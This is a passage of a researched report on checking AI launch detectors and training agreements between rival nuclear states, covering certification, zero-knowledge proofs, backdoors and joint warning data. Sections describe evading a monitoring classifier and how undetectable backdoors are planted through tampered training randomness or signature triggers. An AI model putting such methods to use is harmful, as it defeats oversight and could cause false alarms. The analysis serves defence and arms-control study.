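The inspecting state has equally good reasons to refuse. Rahman and Tajdari tested what happens when an evader has the classifier. One tactic was to run a copy alongside the training and switch to other work whenever the copy began to detect it. Such tactics escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After the researchers retrained the classifier on these tactics, it caught all of them, but when they left a tactic out of the retraining, it caught only 43% to 87% of the training that used that tactic. Harack adds that some tests are themselves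 dangerous, since a test of whether a model understands biological weapons may contain knowledge about them.

Secrecy would give only partial protection, as it does for image classifiers, because the inspected state could practise on a substitute.

Harack proposes running the test on the data inside a protected computer, so that neither state sees the other's contribution. The charity OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated a cooperative version, in which the participants inspected the code and then ran it on private data from several organisations. But if the inspected state can't see the test, it has to rely on strict limits on the output to prevent spying, such as a single yes or no, though even that could reveal the answer to a question the state never agreed to.

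Cankaya's system partly solves this problem by separating the recording of evidence from its assessment. The hashes commit the inspected state to its records before anyone chooses a test. The inspecting state could then reveal its classifier, because the inspected state could no longer change the records. Inspectors could also re-examine old records with better software, so a violator would have to guess what future classifiers might recognise. However, the inspected state would learn from each classifier it saw, so the inspectors would need a steady supply of new ones.

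Judging the records later also conflicts with the purpose of Daley's agreement, which is to give warning. He wants checks during training and a rapid way to challenge suspicious activity, because discovering a violation after a state has trained and copied a model would be too late. During a training run, the inspecting state would still have to either show its rival its current classifier or ask the rival to accept a hidden one.

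## Testing, certifying and proving what a classifier does

A state may want to convince a rival that its missile-launch detector rarely raises false alarms, because a rival that fears being attacked by mistake has more reason to strike first. But the state won't want to hand over the detector, since the rival could use a copy to look for launches the detector misses.

Suppose the owner claims that its detector raises a false alarm on fewer than one in ten million scans when nobody is attacking. A detector that scans every ten seconds completes about 3.2 million scans a year, so it could meet that standard and still raise a false alarm roughly every three years.

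### Thirty million quiet scans

The simplest evidence that a classifier has a low error rate is a long run of trials without errors. If each of *n* independent trials has a chance *p* of an error, the chance of no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A tester who sees no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. The same arithmetic applies to the 21 failed trials of printed decals.

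To support a claim that no more than one scan in ten million produces a false alarm, the owner needs 30 million scans without one, which would take about nine and a half years of live operation. One false alarm would raise the requirement to about 47 million scans. To support a claim of no more than one false alarm a century, the owner would need about three centuries without one.

The owner can save time by running the detector on old recordings that were not used to train it. But scans taken ten seconds apart show nearly the same clouds, so they are not independent. If all the scans within an hour tend to be right or wrong together, 30 million scans amount to about 83,000 independent trials, and the bound weakens to about one in 28,000.

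The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. Ten years of peacetime recordings contain few moments when the sun, a cloud and the satellite line up as they did in 1983, and none of the jamming and unusual flights of a real crisis. Detection is even harder to test. To support a detection rate of 99%, the system would have to detect about 300 attacks without a miss, and the owner would have to simulate all of them.

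Andrew Fishberg, a doctoral student at MIT, applies this reasoning to nuclear command systems in a chapter of *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. His figures come from self-driving cars, the first industry that had to certify opaque AI systems that can kill people. Human drivers have about a one-in-a-million chance of death per hour of driving. Proving that a car is 1,000 times safer would take a billion hours of driving (three billion by the 3/*n* rule), and a billion hours is more than 110,000 years of continuous driving. Any change to the system would restart the count, including retraining a launch detector to recognise a new missile.

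Fishberg also doubts that risk can be calculated here in the usual way, by multiplying the chance of an accident by the harm it would cause. "Practically never" multiplied by a nuclear war gives no usable number. Hayes (2026) similarly argues in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* that existing American methods for estimating the reliability of nuclear command procedures and weapons may give commanders false confidence.

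### Formal verification

*Formal verification* means proving that a system meets a stated requirement in every case its mathematical model covers. Fishberg compares it to the way engineers establish that a bridge is safe. They write down what the bridge must withstand, model its materials mathematically, and show that the design meets the requirements, rather than piling on weight until the bridge collapses. A proof can still hold after some changes to the system. If engineers replace a sensor, they only have to check that the new one meets the assumptions of the proof, without repeating billions of hours of tests.

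Fishberg sorts possible uses of AI in nuclear command into six levels. He thinks neural networks added to launch detection, his Level 1, can have strong guarantees because they work with measurable quantities. He sees no such guarantees for the higher levels, where AI summarises intelligence or recommends actions.

His optimism about launch detectors needs qualifying because, as he warns, a proof is only as good as its model and requirements. "Never come within a metre of a pedestrian" can be written as a formula, but nobody has a formula for "this recording shows a missile attack", which is why developers train a network on examples.

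Even a modest requirement such as "equally reliable everywhere" is ambiguous. If a detector has the same error rates in two regions, its alarms are more likely to be false in the region where launches are rarer. Fishberg cites a theorem that no imperfect classifier can equalise all such measures of reliability when the base rates differ, so the two states would have to agree on which measure matters.

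What engineers can write down is that small changes to a recording should not change the answer. For a recording *x*₀ and a largest allowed change *ε*, the requirement is:

for every *x* within *ε* of *x*₀, the classifier gives *x* the same label as *x*₀

A verifier can't try every *x* because there are too many, so it works through the network one layer at a time. It starts with the range of values each pixel could take, calculates the highest and lowest values each artificial neuron in the first layer could then produce, and uses those limits to do the same for the next layer. If the limits at the last layer guarantee that the score for "no launch" is above the score for "launch", no allowed change can cause a false alarm.

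The limits can become too loose. Suppose two neurons both copy a pixel whose brightness is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the network subtracts one from the other and adds 0.1. The result is always 0.1. A verifier that tracks only each neuron's range has to allow for one being 0.4 while the other is 0.6, so it calculates a range of −0.1 to 0.3 and can't prove that the result is positive. CROWN, a widely used method, gives tighter limits by expressing them as linear formulas in the original pixels, so the two copies cancel out.

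Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues explain in *Certified but Private* (2026) that deciding exactly whether a detector has a weakness around a given recording is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large network. The verification method CROWN is fast because it does not always reach an answer. When it certifies a recording, the certificate is sound, but when it fails to, the detector may or may not have a weakness there.

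### Certificates from random noise

*Randomized smoothing* gives a similar guarantee without looking inside the network, so it also works for large ones. The owner adds random noise to a recording many times, runs the detector on each noisy copy, and takes the most common answer. A small deliberate change to the recording can't alter that answer, because it barely changes the distribution of noisy copies.

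Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel. Let *p*_A be a lower limit on the probability of the most common answer, and *p*_B an upper limit on the probability of the next most common. The answer then stays the same for every change smaller than:

*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It gives 2.33 for *p*_A = 0.99 and −2.33 for *p*_B = 0.01, so *R* is about 1.16 when *σ* = 0.5.

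That is a small change. Brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. The certificate covers turning one pixel from black to white, which is a change of size 1, but not turning two, which is a change of size √2, or about 1.41. If the change is spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each pixel can change by only about 0.5% of the full range.

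The radius is hard to enlarge. The owner has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the 3/*n* rule applies again, and the classifier must give the same answer on about 300 noisy copies to support a *p*_A of 0.99. With 30,000 copies the owner could support 0.9999, but *R* would rise only to 1.86. Stronger noise would also enlarge the radius, but it could hide a distant launch, which may be only a few bright pixels.

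### Why a certificate does not cover a decoy

A decoy is a real object, so it changes the picture far more than a certificate allows. If it changes a patch of 10 by 10 pixels by half the brightness range, the size of the change is 5, more than four times the radius in the example. A painted roof or a cloud drifting in front of the sensor also changes the picture far more than a certificate allows. Engineers could try to certify a detector against some of these changes, such as a patch anywhere in the picture, but they would first have to describe each change mathematically, and an opponent could use one they left out.

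A certificate guarantees that a classifier's answer won't change if the input changes slightly, but not that the answer is correct. A detector that mistook the sunlit clouds of 1983 for missiles could have a valid certificate that it would make the same mistake with slightly different clouds. Each certificate also applies to only one recording, so even certifying a million old recordings wouldn't guarantee anything about the new one that sets off the next alarm.

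Certificates mostly address the rival's worry about tampering. They show that someone who can make only faint changes to the data can't cause a false alarm by altering a recording that passed certification. They are weak evidence for the owner's claim of a false-alarm rate of one in ten million.

### Proving a result about a hidden model

Tests and certificates both require the rival to believe the owner's report of them. The owner could run the tests on a better detector than the one it describes, or leave out the failures. A zero-knowledge proof can deal with this kind of cheating.

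The owner first publishes a *commitment* to the detector, a short fingerprint computed from all its weights. The fingerprint hides the weights, but the owner can't later find different weights that match it. The two states then agree on test recordings. Because the commitment came first, the owner can't adjust the detector to suit them. Finally, the owner runs the detector on the recordings and proves that the committed weights produced, for example, no false alarms. If there were errors, the proof could reveal only their number, so the rival wouldn't learn which recordings the detector misclassified.

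To make such a proof, the owner writes the network's calculation as a very large set of equations between whole numbers. It then shows that it knows values that satisfy all the equations, without revealing them. Most of the calculation consists of long sums, which a method called sumcheck can verify efficiently. In each round the verifier sends a random number, the owner answers, and the remaining sum is half as long. A sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds, and a false total would almost certainly be caught. For operations that aren't sums, the owner shows that each pair of input and output appears in a table that both sides have agreed on.

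*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains why these proofs are slow to produce. AI chips are built for approximate arithmetic with short numbers, whereas proofs need exact arithmetic with numbers that are often about 256 bits long. The proof must also account for every intermediate value in the calculation. For one step of fine-tuning (further training) on a model with 7 billion parameters, the proving program allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and it fits on one chip only because it handles one layer at a time. According to *Jolt Atlas* (2026), general-purpose proof systems take 100,000 to a million times as long as the calculation itself. Systems designed for neural networks are much faster.

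The table gives some reported resource requirements. The figures for the image classifier come from *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), those for the 7-billion-parameter model from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the rest from Xia and colleagues. The hardware and settings differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. A token is a word or part of a word.

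| What the proof covers | Parameters | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from an image classifier | 15 million | 88 seconds |
| One token written by GPT-2, an early language model | 124 million | 0.34–0.47 seconds |
| One full pass of a language model | 7 billion | 6.5 minutes |
| One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 13 minutes |
| One fine-tuning step | 3–13 billion | 2–4 minutes |

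Checking a proof is much faster, taking 2.4 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter model. Proving speeds may also be rising quickly, since Xia and colleagues list a vendor's report of 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model. However, *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four vendors and found that none offered zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers as a product. It considers the overhead prohibitive for the largest models.

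A launch detector doesn't have to be that large. If it were the size of the image classifier in the table, proving its answer on each of 30 million recordings would take one machine about 84 years, or 1,000 machines about a month. A nuclear state could afford 1,000 machines. The computing time that proofs need is therefore an obstacle to checking what a rival's data centres compute, but probably not to checking a small classifier.

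Faster methods exist, but they require more trust. *Towards Verifiable AI* also describes a scheme that commits to a calculation in about six milliseconds. The scheme replaces the cryptographic assumptions with assumptions about how neural networks behave, which a hostile state would test much harder than an ordinary customer would. Special chips that certify which programs they are running are also fast, but the rival would have to trust the chip's maker.

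### What the proof leaves open

The proof covers only the recordings used in the test, and either the rival or the owner has to supply them. The rival would need to know what the owner's sensors produce, which is secret. The owner could choose easy recordings or invent them. Having the satellite sign its recordings would not prevent this, because the owner built the satellite and could have kept a copy of its signing key. The rival's own missile tests offer a partial solution, because the rival knows when they took place. The owner could commit to its recordings from those dates and prove that the detector flagged the launches. This would provide evidence about how well the detector catches ordinary test launches, but not about other launches or false alarms.

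The owner could also commit to one detector and use another. An inspector can handle a radiation detector, but the rival will never see the computers in the owner's warning centre. Even an honest owner will update its software, and each new version needs a new commitment and new proofs.

A proof might be most useful after a false alarm. If the owner had put its forces on alert, it could prove that the committed detector had raised the alarm when given a particular recording. This would give the rival some evidence that the alert was a mistake and not a pretext. The rival would still have to determine whether the recording was genuine, and even a proof that took 88 seconds would be slow in a crisis.

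PANDA, a program by Zhong and colleagues, proves in zero knowledge that CROWN certified a hidden network for a particular input. The main obstacle was the S-shaped function that many neurons apply to their sums. CROWN replaces this curve with a straight line above it and another below it, and the proof must show that the curve stays between them throughout a range. It can't check every point, but the gap between a line and a smooth curve is always smallest either at an end of the range or where the two have the same slope. An S-shaped curve has the same slope as a given line in at most two places, so checking those and the two ends is enough.

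For a network of 2.9 million parameters that reads handwritten digits, PANDA took less than four minutes to make a proof and about ten seconds to check it. CROWN alone took less than half a second. A network with the S-shaped function took about five and a half minutes. The closest earlier system could handle networks of only about 100 parameters.

These times come from simplified versions of the protocols that do not hide everything, but Zhong and colleagues estimate that full secrecy would slow the proofs only slightly. PANDA also reveals the number and size of the layers, though the owner could disguise this by adding dummy layers. The proof applies to a version of the network that uses whole numbers. In tests, this version differed only slightly from the original, but nobody has proved that the differences are always small. The certificates are no stronger than before, so they still would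 not cover a decoy.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Even if the owner let the rival study every weight in the detector, both states would want to know that it contained no backdoor. A contractor or foreign agent who had planted one could set off a false alarm at will. Ordinary tests would not find the backdoor, because the chance that a test recording contains the trigger is practically zero.

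Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that even a thorough inspection might not find a backdoor. They call a backdoor undetectable if no program that runs in a reasonable time can distinguish the tampered model from an honestly trained one. They gave two kinds of construction, each of which hides the backdoor from a different kind of inspector.

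One kind of backdoor uses digital signatures and works on any model. The person who trains the model adds a part that changes the answer only when faint details of the input form a valid signature. An inspector who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, and seeing some triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that an inspector who can read the weights can easily find the part that checks the signature.

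The other kind of backdoor is hidden even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method starts from. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that finding the backdoor is as hard as solving certain mathematical problems that researchers believe no efficient program can solve. The problem concerns *lattices* (regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions) for one type of network, and a hidden pattern in random data for another.

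This result is consistent with CROWN, which can prove that no small change alters the answer for a given recording. A sound certificate rules out a backdoor within its radius, so a sound verifier cannot certify the tampered networks. If a fast one could certify the untampered networks, it would distinguish the two, and the proof shows that no fast method can. So for networks of this type, any fast, sound verifier must nearly always fail to certify the untampered ones too. Certificates remain possible for other networks, especially small ones and those trained to be easy to verify.

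According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the part of the 2022 proof about full inspection covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, and nobody had tried it on a real network. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add that in the lattice-based construction, an outsider without the key can find changes that fool the model even more effectively than the backdoor does. The backdoor therefore gives its owner no special power, even though it is well hidden.

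Bogdanov and colleagues extended the result to deep networks. Their result holds when the first layer compresses the input using fixed random weights, the later layers don't stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers, as pixel values usually are. Unlike the earlier backdoors, theirs lets the trainer make a large change to an input while barely changing the network's output, so a launch detector might treat a heavily altered recording as if nothing had changed. A certificate against small changes would not cover this. The tampered and honest networks are so similar statistically that even someone with unlimited computing power could rarely tell them apart.

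Other researchers are working towards constructions for networks in common use. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a recent one for existing image classifiers, which comes with a proof of undetectability, and another that has so far withstood several defences in experiments. An earlier construction covers language models, but it relies on a program-scrambling technique that is far too slow to use.

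Inspection still has some use despite these results. Many known backdoors come from corrupted training examples, and Goldwasser and colleagues expected these to usually leave traces. The title of a later paper, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), also separates backdoors made by corrupting training data from cryptographic ones. An inspection that finds nothing is therefore some evidence against a crude backdoor but very little against one planted by a capable intelligence service.

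### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that one way to deal with backdoors without detecting them is to prove that the training followed the agreed method. A trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, so the inspectors would have to supply those numbers or produce them jointly with the trainer. Two rival states could produce them jointly quite easily. Each commits to a secret number, both reveal them, and the sum is random as long as either side chose its number at random. Proving the training would take much more computation than proving one answer. It would also work only if both sides knew the training method in advance, and the owner may regard its method as secret.

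Researchers have shown that backdoors based on signatures can survive a little further training of the finished model. Adding random noise to each input, as in randomized smoothing, can counter a backdoor if the defender knows how large the trigger is, but a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a larger trigger.

This kind of backdoor would be harder to trigger in a launch detector than in the bank's loan program that Goldwasser and colleagues use as an example. A loan applicant can type exact figures into a form, but someone who hid the triggering signature in the faintest details of an infrared picture would need to control those details exactly, and sensor noise would scramble them. The attacker would probably have to alter the data after it left the sensor. Authenticating the data with digital signatures would block that route, so it is part of the defence.

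### What the cryptographic findings of late 2026 change

Signatures, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs all depend on mathematical problems that are assumed to be too hard to solve quickly. Researchers have not proved this, but they assume it because many people have tried and failed to solve them. In 2026 people began using AI models to try as well. That July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme that was designed to resist quantum computers but was not used by any system in service.

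The November findings concern a quantum algorithm that an AI model at Anthropic found for problems involving *structured* lattices, whose regular patterns make cryptography faster. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, says the attack does not threaten the current American standards, including the signature scheme ML-DSA. The attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on a quantum computer even against the smallest versions of these standards. But the number of steps grows much more slowly with lattice size than experts had expected, and the panel expects the attack to improve. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organisations that already use the standards to do nothing for now, because a hurried change is more likely to introduce a mistake.

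A quantum computer could break older signature schemes with far less effort, so CIRG recommends continuing the move to the new standards. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that in early December Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and other companies joined the US National Security Agency (NSA) in urging a fast move.

For a launch detector, the consequences depend on what the cryptography is protecting:

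- **Signed sensor data.** Anyone who breaks the scheme can forge new recordings, and can also forge old ones with a false date. States can protect an archive by exchanging copies or fingerprints of it now, while the signatures are still sound.
- **Zero-knowledge proofs.** Many of the systems for large models, and PANDA, use elliptic curves, which a quantum computer could break. It could then produce proofs of false statements. Xia and colleagues consider systems built on hash functions likely to resist this. A proof that the rival checked before such a computer existed would remain convincing.
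- **Hidden weights.** Some commitments would keep the detector secret even if their mathematics failed, and others would not. An owner that wants to hide a detector for decades should choose the first kind.
- **Undetectable backdoors.** The lattice-based ones rely on *unstructured* lattices. Anthropic found no better attack on those, and CIRG says that some of its other results strengthen the case for them. The November findings therefore do not help inspectors find these backdoors.

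The risk is harder to judge because a state that relies on a signature scheme can't know whether its rival has secretly found an attack. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes behind-the-scenes efforts during the dispute over encryption, so the published findings may not include everything governments know.

CIRG recommends designing systems so that their owners can quickly replace a broken scheme, which NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) calls crypto agility. This is difficult for a sensor that rivals have to trust, because both sides seal it so that nobody can alter its program, and any way to install a new signature scheme would also be a way to tamper. CIRG also suggests combining schemes based on different mathematics, which suits a sealed sensor better. If the sensor signs every recording with two such schemes, a forger has to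 break both, and the two states have time to arrange a supervised replacement when the first one fails.

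## Shared warning data, joint tests and national safety reviews

A state can also try to reassure a rival without proving anything about its software. It can share what its warning sensors detect, announce its missile tests in advance, promise to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions, or review its own systems and fix the faults it finds. These steps reveal fewer secrets than an inspection, but a rival can check only some of them.

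### A warning centre in a Moscow schoolhouse

In September 1998 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced that their countries would exchange information on missile launches, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Clinton and Vladimir Putin, Yeltsin's successor, signed the detailed agreement in June 2000. It provided for a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would work side by side around the clock, monitoring data from both countries' warning systems. The two governments hoped the center would prevent a false warning from causing a real launch.

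Under the *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2000), each side would report the time, area and direction of a ballistic missile launch, the general class of missile, and the expected time and area of impact. Reports on space rockets would leave out the impact details.

To protect the secrets of its sensors, each side would process its data before sending them and would not say which satellite or radar they came from. In the U.S. Department of Defense background briefing *US-Russia Shared Early Warning Agreement* (2000), a senior official explained that the two sides had decided not to merge their data. Each would have its own screen, and officers would compare the two by eye. Separate screens would also have kept a fault in one country's computers from spreading to the other's display.

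The two sides planned to expand the exchange over about a year. They would start with their own long-range missiles and space rockets, then add missiles with ranges down to about 500 kilometres, and finally launches by other countries towards either of them. The site was an old school about 40 minutes from the centre of Moscow. The two countries would have shared the cost of buying and renovating it, about $7 million.

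Russian and American officers had already monitored launches together in Colorado Springs over the New Year of 2000, when many people feared that computers would misread the date. One official called it an operation in which "there wasn't much going on". The operation was good evidence that the officers could work together, but not that they would believe each other during an alarm.

### What a blank screen is worth

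The centre would have been most useful for launches by other countries. If North Korea had fired a rocket towards the United States, both screens could have shown where it came from, and American officers would not have had to wonder whether it was Russian.

It would have helped much less with an alarm like the one in 1983. A Russian officer whose satellites reported five American missiles could have looked at the American screen and seen no launches. But an American government that really was attacking would have kept its screen blank too. In terms of odds:

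odds of attack after a blank screen = odds before × P(blank | attack) ÷ P(blank | no attack)

If an attacker would certainly blank its screen, a blank screen is almost certain whether or not an attack is under way, so the officer learns nothing from it. If the attacker had an even chance of failing to blank it, seeing a blank screen would lower a 10% suspicion of attack to about 5%.

Forden raised a similar objection at a seminar in 2001, arguing that Moscow would not rely on American information when relations were tense, Fox News reported at the time. The Cato Institute's *Reducing Common Danger* makes the same argument and recommends helping Russia repair its own satellites, whose data Russian officers would believe. It presents joint centres for China, India and Pakistan as more promising if Russia and the United States supplied the data, because a supplier outside the conflict would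 have less reason to lie.

Years of accurate American reports would not have removed the doubt, even if Russia had checked them against real launches with its own sensors, because a state planning a surprise attack would also report honestly until the day it attacked. The Pentagon answered that, after the Cold War, it worried less about deliberate launches than about misread events. That was reasonable, since the 1995 alarm came from a misread research rocket. But the agreement covered such rockets only loosely. They are neither space launchers nor, in the ordinary sense, ballistic missiles, so each side might have been free to decide whether to report them.

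### Eight years of arguing about liability

The centre never opened. In the recorded disputes, which had little to do with missiles, Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on the equipment it brought in and to accept liability for the construction work. American officials feared setting a precedent that would cause trouble elsewhere. The 2000 agreement had left both questions for later and prohibited construction until the two sides settled liability. The change of president from Clinton to George W. Bush also slowed the project.

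American and Russian lawyers were still negotiating the data exchange center's terms in June 2008, according to a leaked U.S. State Department cable, *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008). When the Russians asked what damage the Americans expected, their examples included a drunken visitor who destroyed computers and an accident in the car park. The Russian lawyers provisionally accepted that the governments would not sue each other, but they wanted American contractors to carry insurance and be subject to Russian law. The agreement would last ten years unless both sides extended it.

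The two governments would probably have settled this legal dispute sooner if they had urgently wanted the centre, so the dispute may have partly reflected weak interest. But it also shows how much more governments have to agree on when they exchange data in a shared building. The same dispute delayed a companion agreement on announcing launches in advance, although announcements can be sent over an ordinary communications link.

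### Announcing launches in advance

Older agreements to give notice of missile launches have survived. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other before launching intercontinental or submarine-launched missiles, and Russia and China made a similar agreement in 2009. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) reports that Washington and Moscow still carry out theirs, and that India and Pakistan also have a working arrangement. The Hague Code of Conduct has the most members, with 145 countries. It encourages early notice of missile and space launches but sets no deadline and does not define precisely which rockets it covers.

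China has not joined the Hague Code. In July 2026 it launched a nuclear-capable missile from a submarine into the South Pacific, and the missile is believed to have landed near Tuvalu, according to Island Times' *Australia Joins U.S.-Led Rebuke of Chinese Missile Launch* (2026). On August 11 the United States and more than 40 other countries called for better notice of such launches. In the text from the Mission of Norway, they ask for at least 24 hours' warning and details such as the general class of missile.

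Russia rejected the call. Lenta.ru reported that the Russian foreign ministry described the 24-hour proposal as unrealistic and muddled, and Vedomosti reported that Russia did not consider the call addressed to it. That may be partly because Russia already notifies the United States and China.

A launch notice is unusually easy to check because the rival's satellites and radars can confirm whether a missile took off at the stated time and flew in the stated direction. They can also detect unannounced launches. An attacker could disguise a missile as an announced test, but it would have to leave the declared path to reach its target, and radars could detect that. A notice is more likely to fail inside the receiving state, as Norway's did in 1995.

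Launch notices also help to test a warning system. The operator knows in advance when and roughly where a real missile will fly, so it can check whether its detector catches the launch. However, recordings of the launch may also help its software recognise that type of missile in a war.

### Measures for AI in warning systems

Diplomats call steps like these *confidence-building measures*, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) looks for measures suited to AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation in California, carried out the study, and the US State Department paid for it.

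The researchers held interviews and discussions and ran an exercise in which players acted as national security advisers during a crisis among four fictional countries. The players trusted human sources more than AI systems. Some would have left the AI switched on during the crisis to measure its accuracy, but would not have relied on it. They also feared that a rival would rush its system into service without proper tests.

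Helping a rival test its warning software makes an accidental war less likely, but sharing too much about testing could help the rival build better military systems. Technical participants thought states could agree on common standards and benchmarks without revealing sensitive methods. Other players suggested telling the rival that the AI systems were still experimental. The rival would have no way to check this claim, which a state with a system in full service could also make.

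The study sets out twelve measures in four groups. It arranges examples of each from less to more effort and international collaboration, but does not rank the measures by how much they would help. The last column below adds what a rival could check.

| Kind of measure | Example needing little effort | Example needing much more | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | An official rules out an AI version of "Dead Hand", the Soviet system for automatic retaliation | Nuclear states sign an agreement | Very little without access to the systems |
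| Testing and safety | An official promises national testing standards | Several states agree on standards and accept inspections | The standards, and whatever inspectors may see |
| Communication | An ambassador messages a counterpart about an incident | American, Russian and Chinese leaders share a hotline | Whether the line works and someone answers |
| Education and exchange | A department briefs its staff about AI | Officials and researchers from several countries meet regularly | Who attends and what they publish |

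Since the study, governments have mostly tried the easier measures. American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

It was notable that two rivals agreed to this promise, but it is almost impossible to check. Suppose software reports an attack with 99% confidence, and a president with six minutes left to decide approves a counterstrike. A person has made the decision, so the state has kept its promise, even if the president did little more than accept the software's assessment. The promise also does not cover the detector that raised the alarm. The promise may still help at home, because an official who wanted to automate launches would have to argue for breaking a public commitment.

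In 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The United States and Russia were among the few states that voted against it, probably partly because of its scope. A state can accept human control over launches and still object to a text that also covers warning and communications, where its armed forces want to use AI. The resolution is not binding and gives no one inspection rights.

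### Reviewing one's own systems

A *fail-safe review* is a thorough, independent and periodic examination of a country's nuclear weapons and related systems. Reviewers look for ways someone could use the weapons by accident, through a misunderstanding or without permission. At NORAD in the 1970s, reviewers might have checked whether test data could reach the live display, and whether anyone could see the messages the computers were sending out.

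In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for reviews that cover AI in every country with nuclear weapons. Isabelle Williams, who wrote it, argues that some assumptions behind earlier reviews may no longer hold: that systems mostly behave as their designers intended, that engineers can test them adequately, and that human judgement is central to decisions.

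She also wants reviewers to look beyond the launch decision, because AI is entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting. The false report about the Chinese ship supports her point. The chatbot that misidentified the cargo was not part of any nuclear command system, but its mistake could have started a crisis, and warning crews would then have been more inclined to believe an alarm.

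Reviewers of a machine-learning launch detector might ask who can retrain it and with what data. They could check whether crews can still open the original image, and what happens when a new version disagrees with the old one. They could also give a crew an unannounced false alarm, on equipment isolated from the live system, and see whether anyone questions it.

A rival learns very little from an announcement that a secret review went well, because a government with a dangerous system could announce the same result. The same difficulty arose among experts trying to cooperate. For the National Academy of Sciences' *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021), American and Russian committees studied the benefits of sharing missile-tracking data. The Russian committee calculated that stopping one warhead would take two interceptors with sharing, rather than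 four to six. It used secret simulations because Russian officials would find them more credible, but the American committee could not check them or their assumptions.

A review is more convincing to a rival when it admits faults and leads to visible or expensive repairs. Hart and Goldwater's 1980 report publicly described NORAD's faults, and NORAD later built its separate test facility. Soviet officials could read about both. They could not confirm every detail, but a government has little reason to invent embarrassing faults in its own warning system.

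Such openness has limits, since describing an unrepaired fault would help an attacker. A state could publish the questions its reviewers asked and describe faults after repairing them. Even an entirely secret review makes the rival safer if it removes a cause of false alarms, although the rival won't know this and may remain just as afraid.

### A shared set of test recordings

States could also test their detectors on the same recordings. The United States and Russia once planned a project, the Russian-American Observation Satellites (RAMOS), that would have supplied some. Two satellites, one from each country, would have watched the same scenes at the same time. According to the National Academy of Sciences study, the main military aim was to record the natural background, along with objects such as aircraft and research rockets, so that both countries could calibrate their sensors. As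 a trial, existing satellites from both sides would have measured something harmless, such as a mountain, and a joint team would have compared the processed data. The project ended in 2004, reportedly because the two countries could not agree on terms.

A more modest arrangement could start with infrared recordings from commercial satellites. Both states would help collect examples of sunlit clouds, forest fires, falling rocket stages and other harmless things that might look like a launch. They would add recordings of missile tests that the testing state had announced, so everyone would know what those recordings showed. A neutral body would publish most of the collection and keep the rest secret.

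Once a year, each state would run its detector in its own building on some of the secret recordings, while the neutral body's staff watched. The staff would report how many harmless events the detector had mistaken for missiles and how many announced launches it had missed. The launches are necessary because a detector that never raised an alarm would otherwise get a perfect score. Including them would reveal little, since countries already expect American and Russian systems to see their launches. The test would leave out simulated attacks, because a list of the attacks a detector missed would help an attacker.

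The collection would have to be large. NORAD held about seven routine conferences a day in 1979 and early 1980. Suppose a modern detector faced as many confusing but harmless events. If it made no mistakes on 300 independent test recordings, the 3/*n* rule would give 95% confidence that its error rate was at most 1%, which could still mean a false alarm every two weeks. With no mistakes on 3,000 recordings, the upper limit would be 0.1%, or about one false alarm every five months. Collecting that many should be feasible, since NORAD had about 3,000 such events in 15 months.

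The largest technical weakness is that each detector is designed for a particular sensor's data. A program made for an American warning satellite might perform badly on a commercial recording, or not run at all. Each state would have to adapt its detector, so the version tested would differ from the one in service. A state could instead use its own satellites' recordings of the same events, but it could edit them before the test. Cryptographic proofs could show that a particular program produced the score, but not that the warning centre uses that program.

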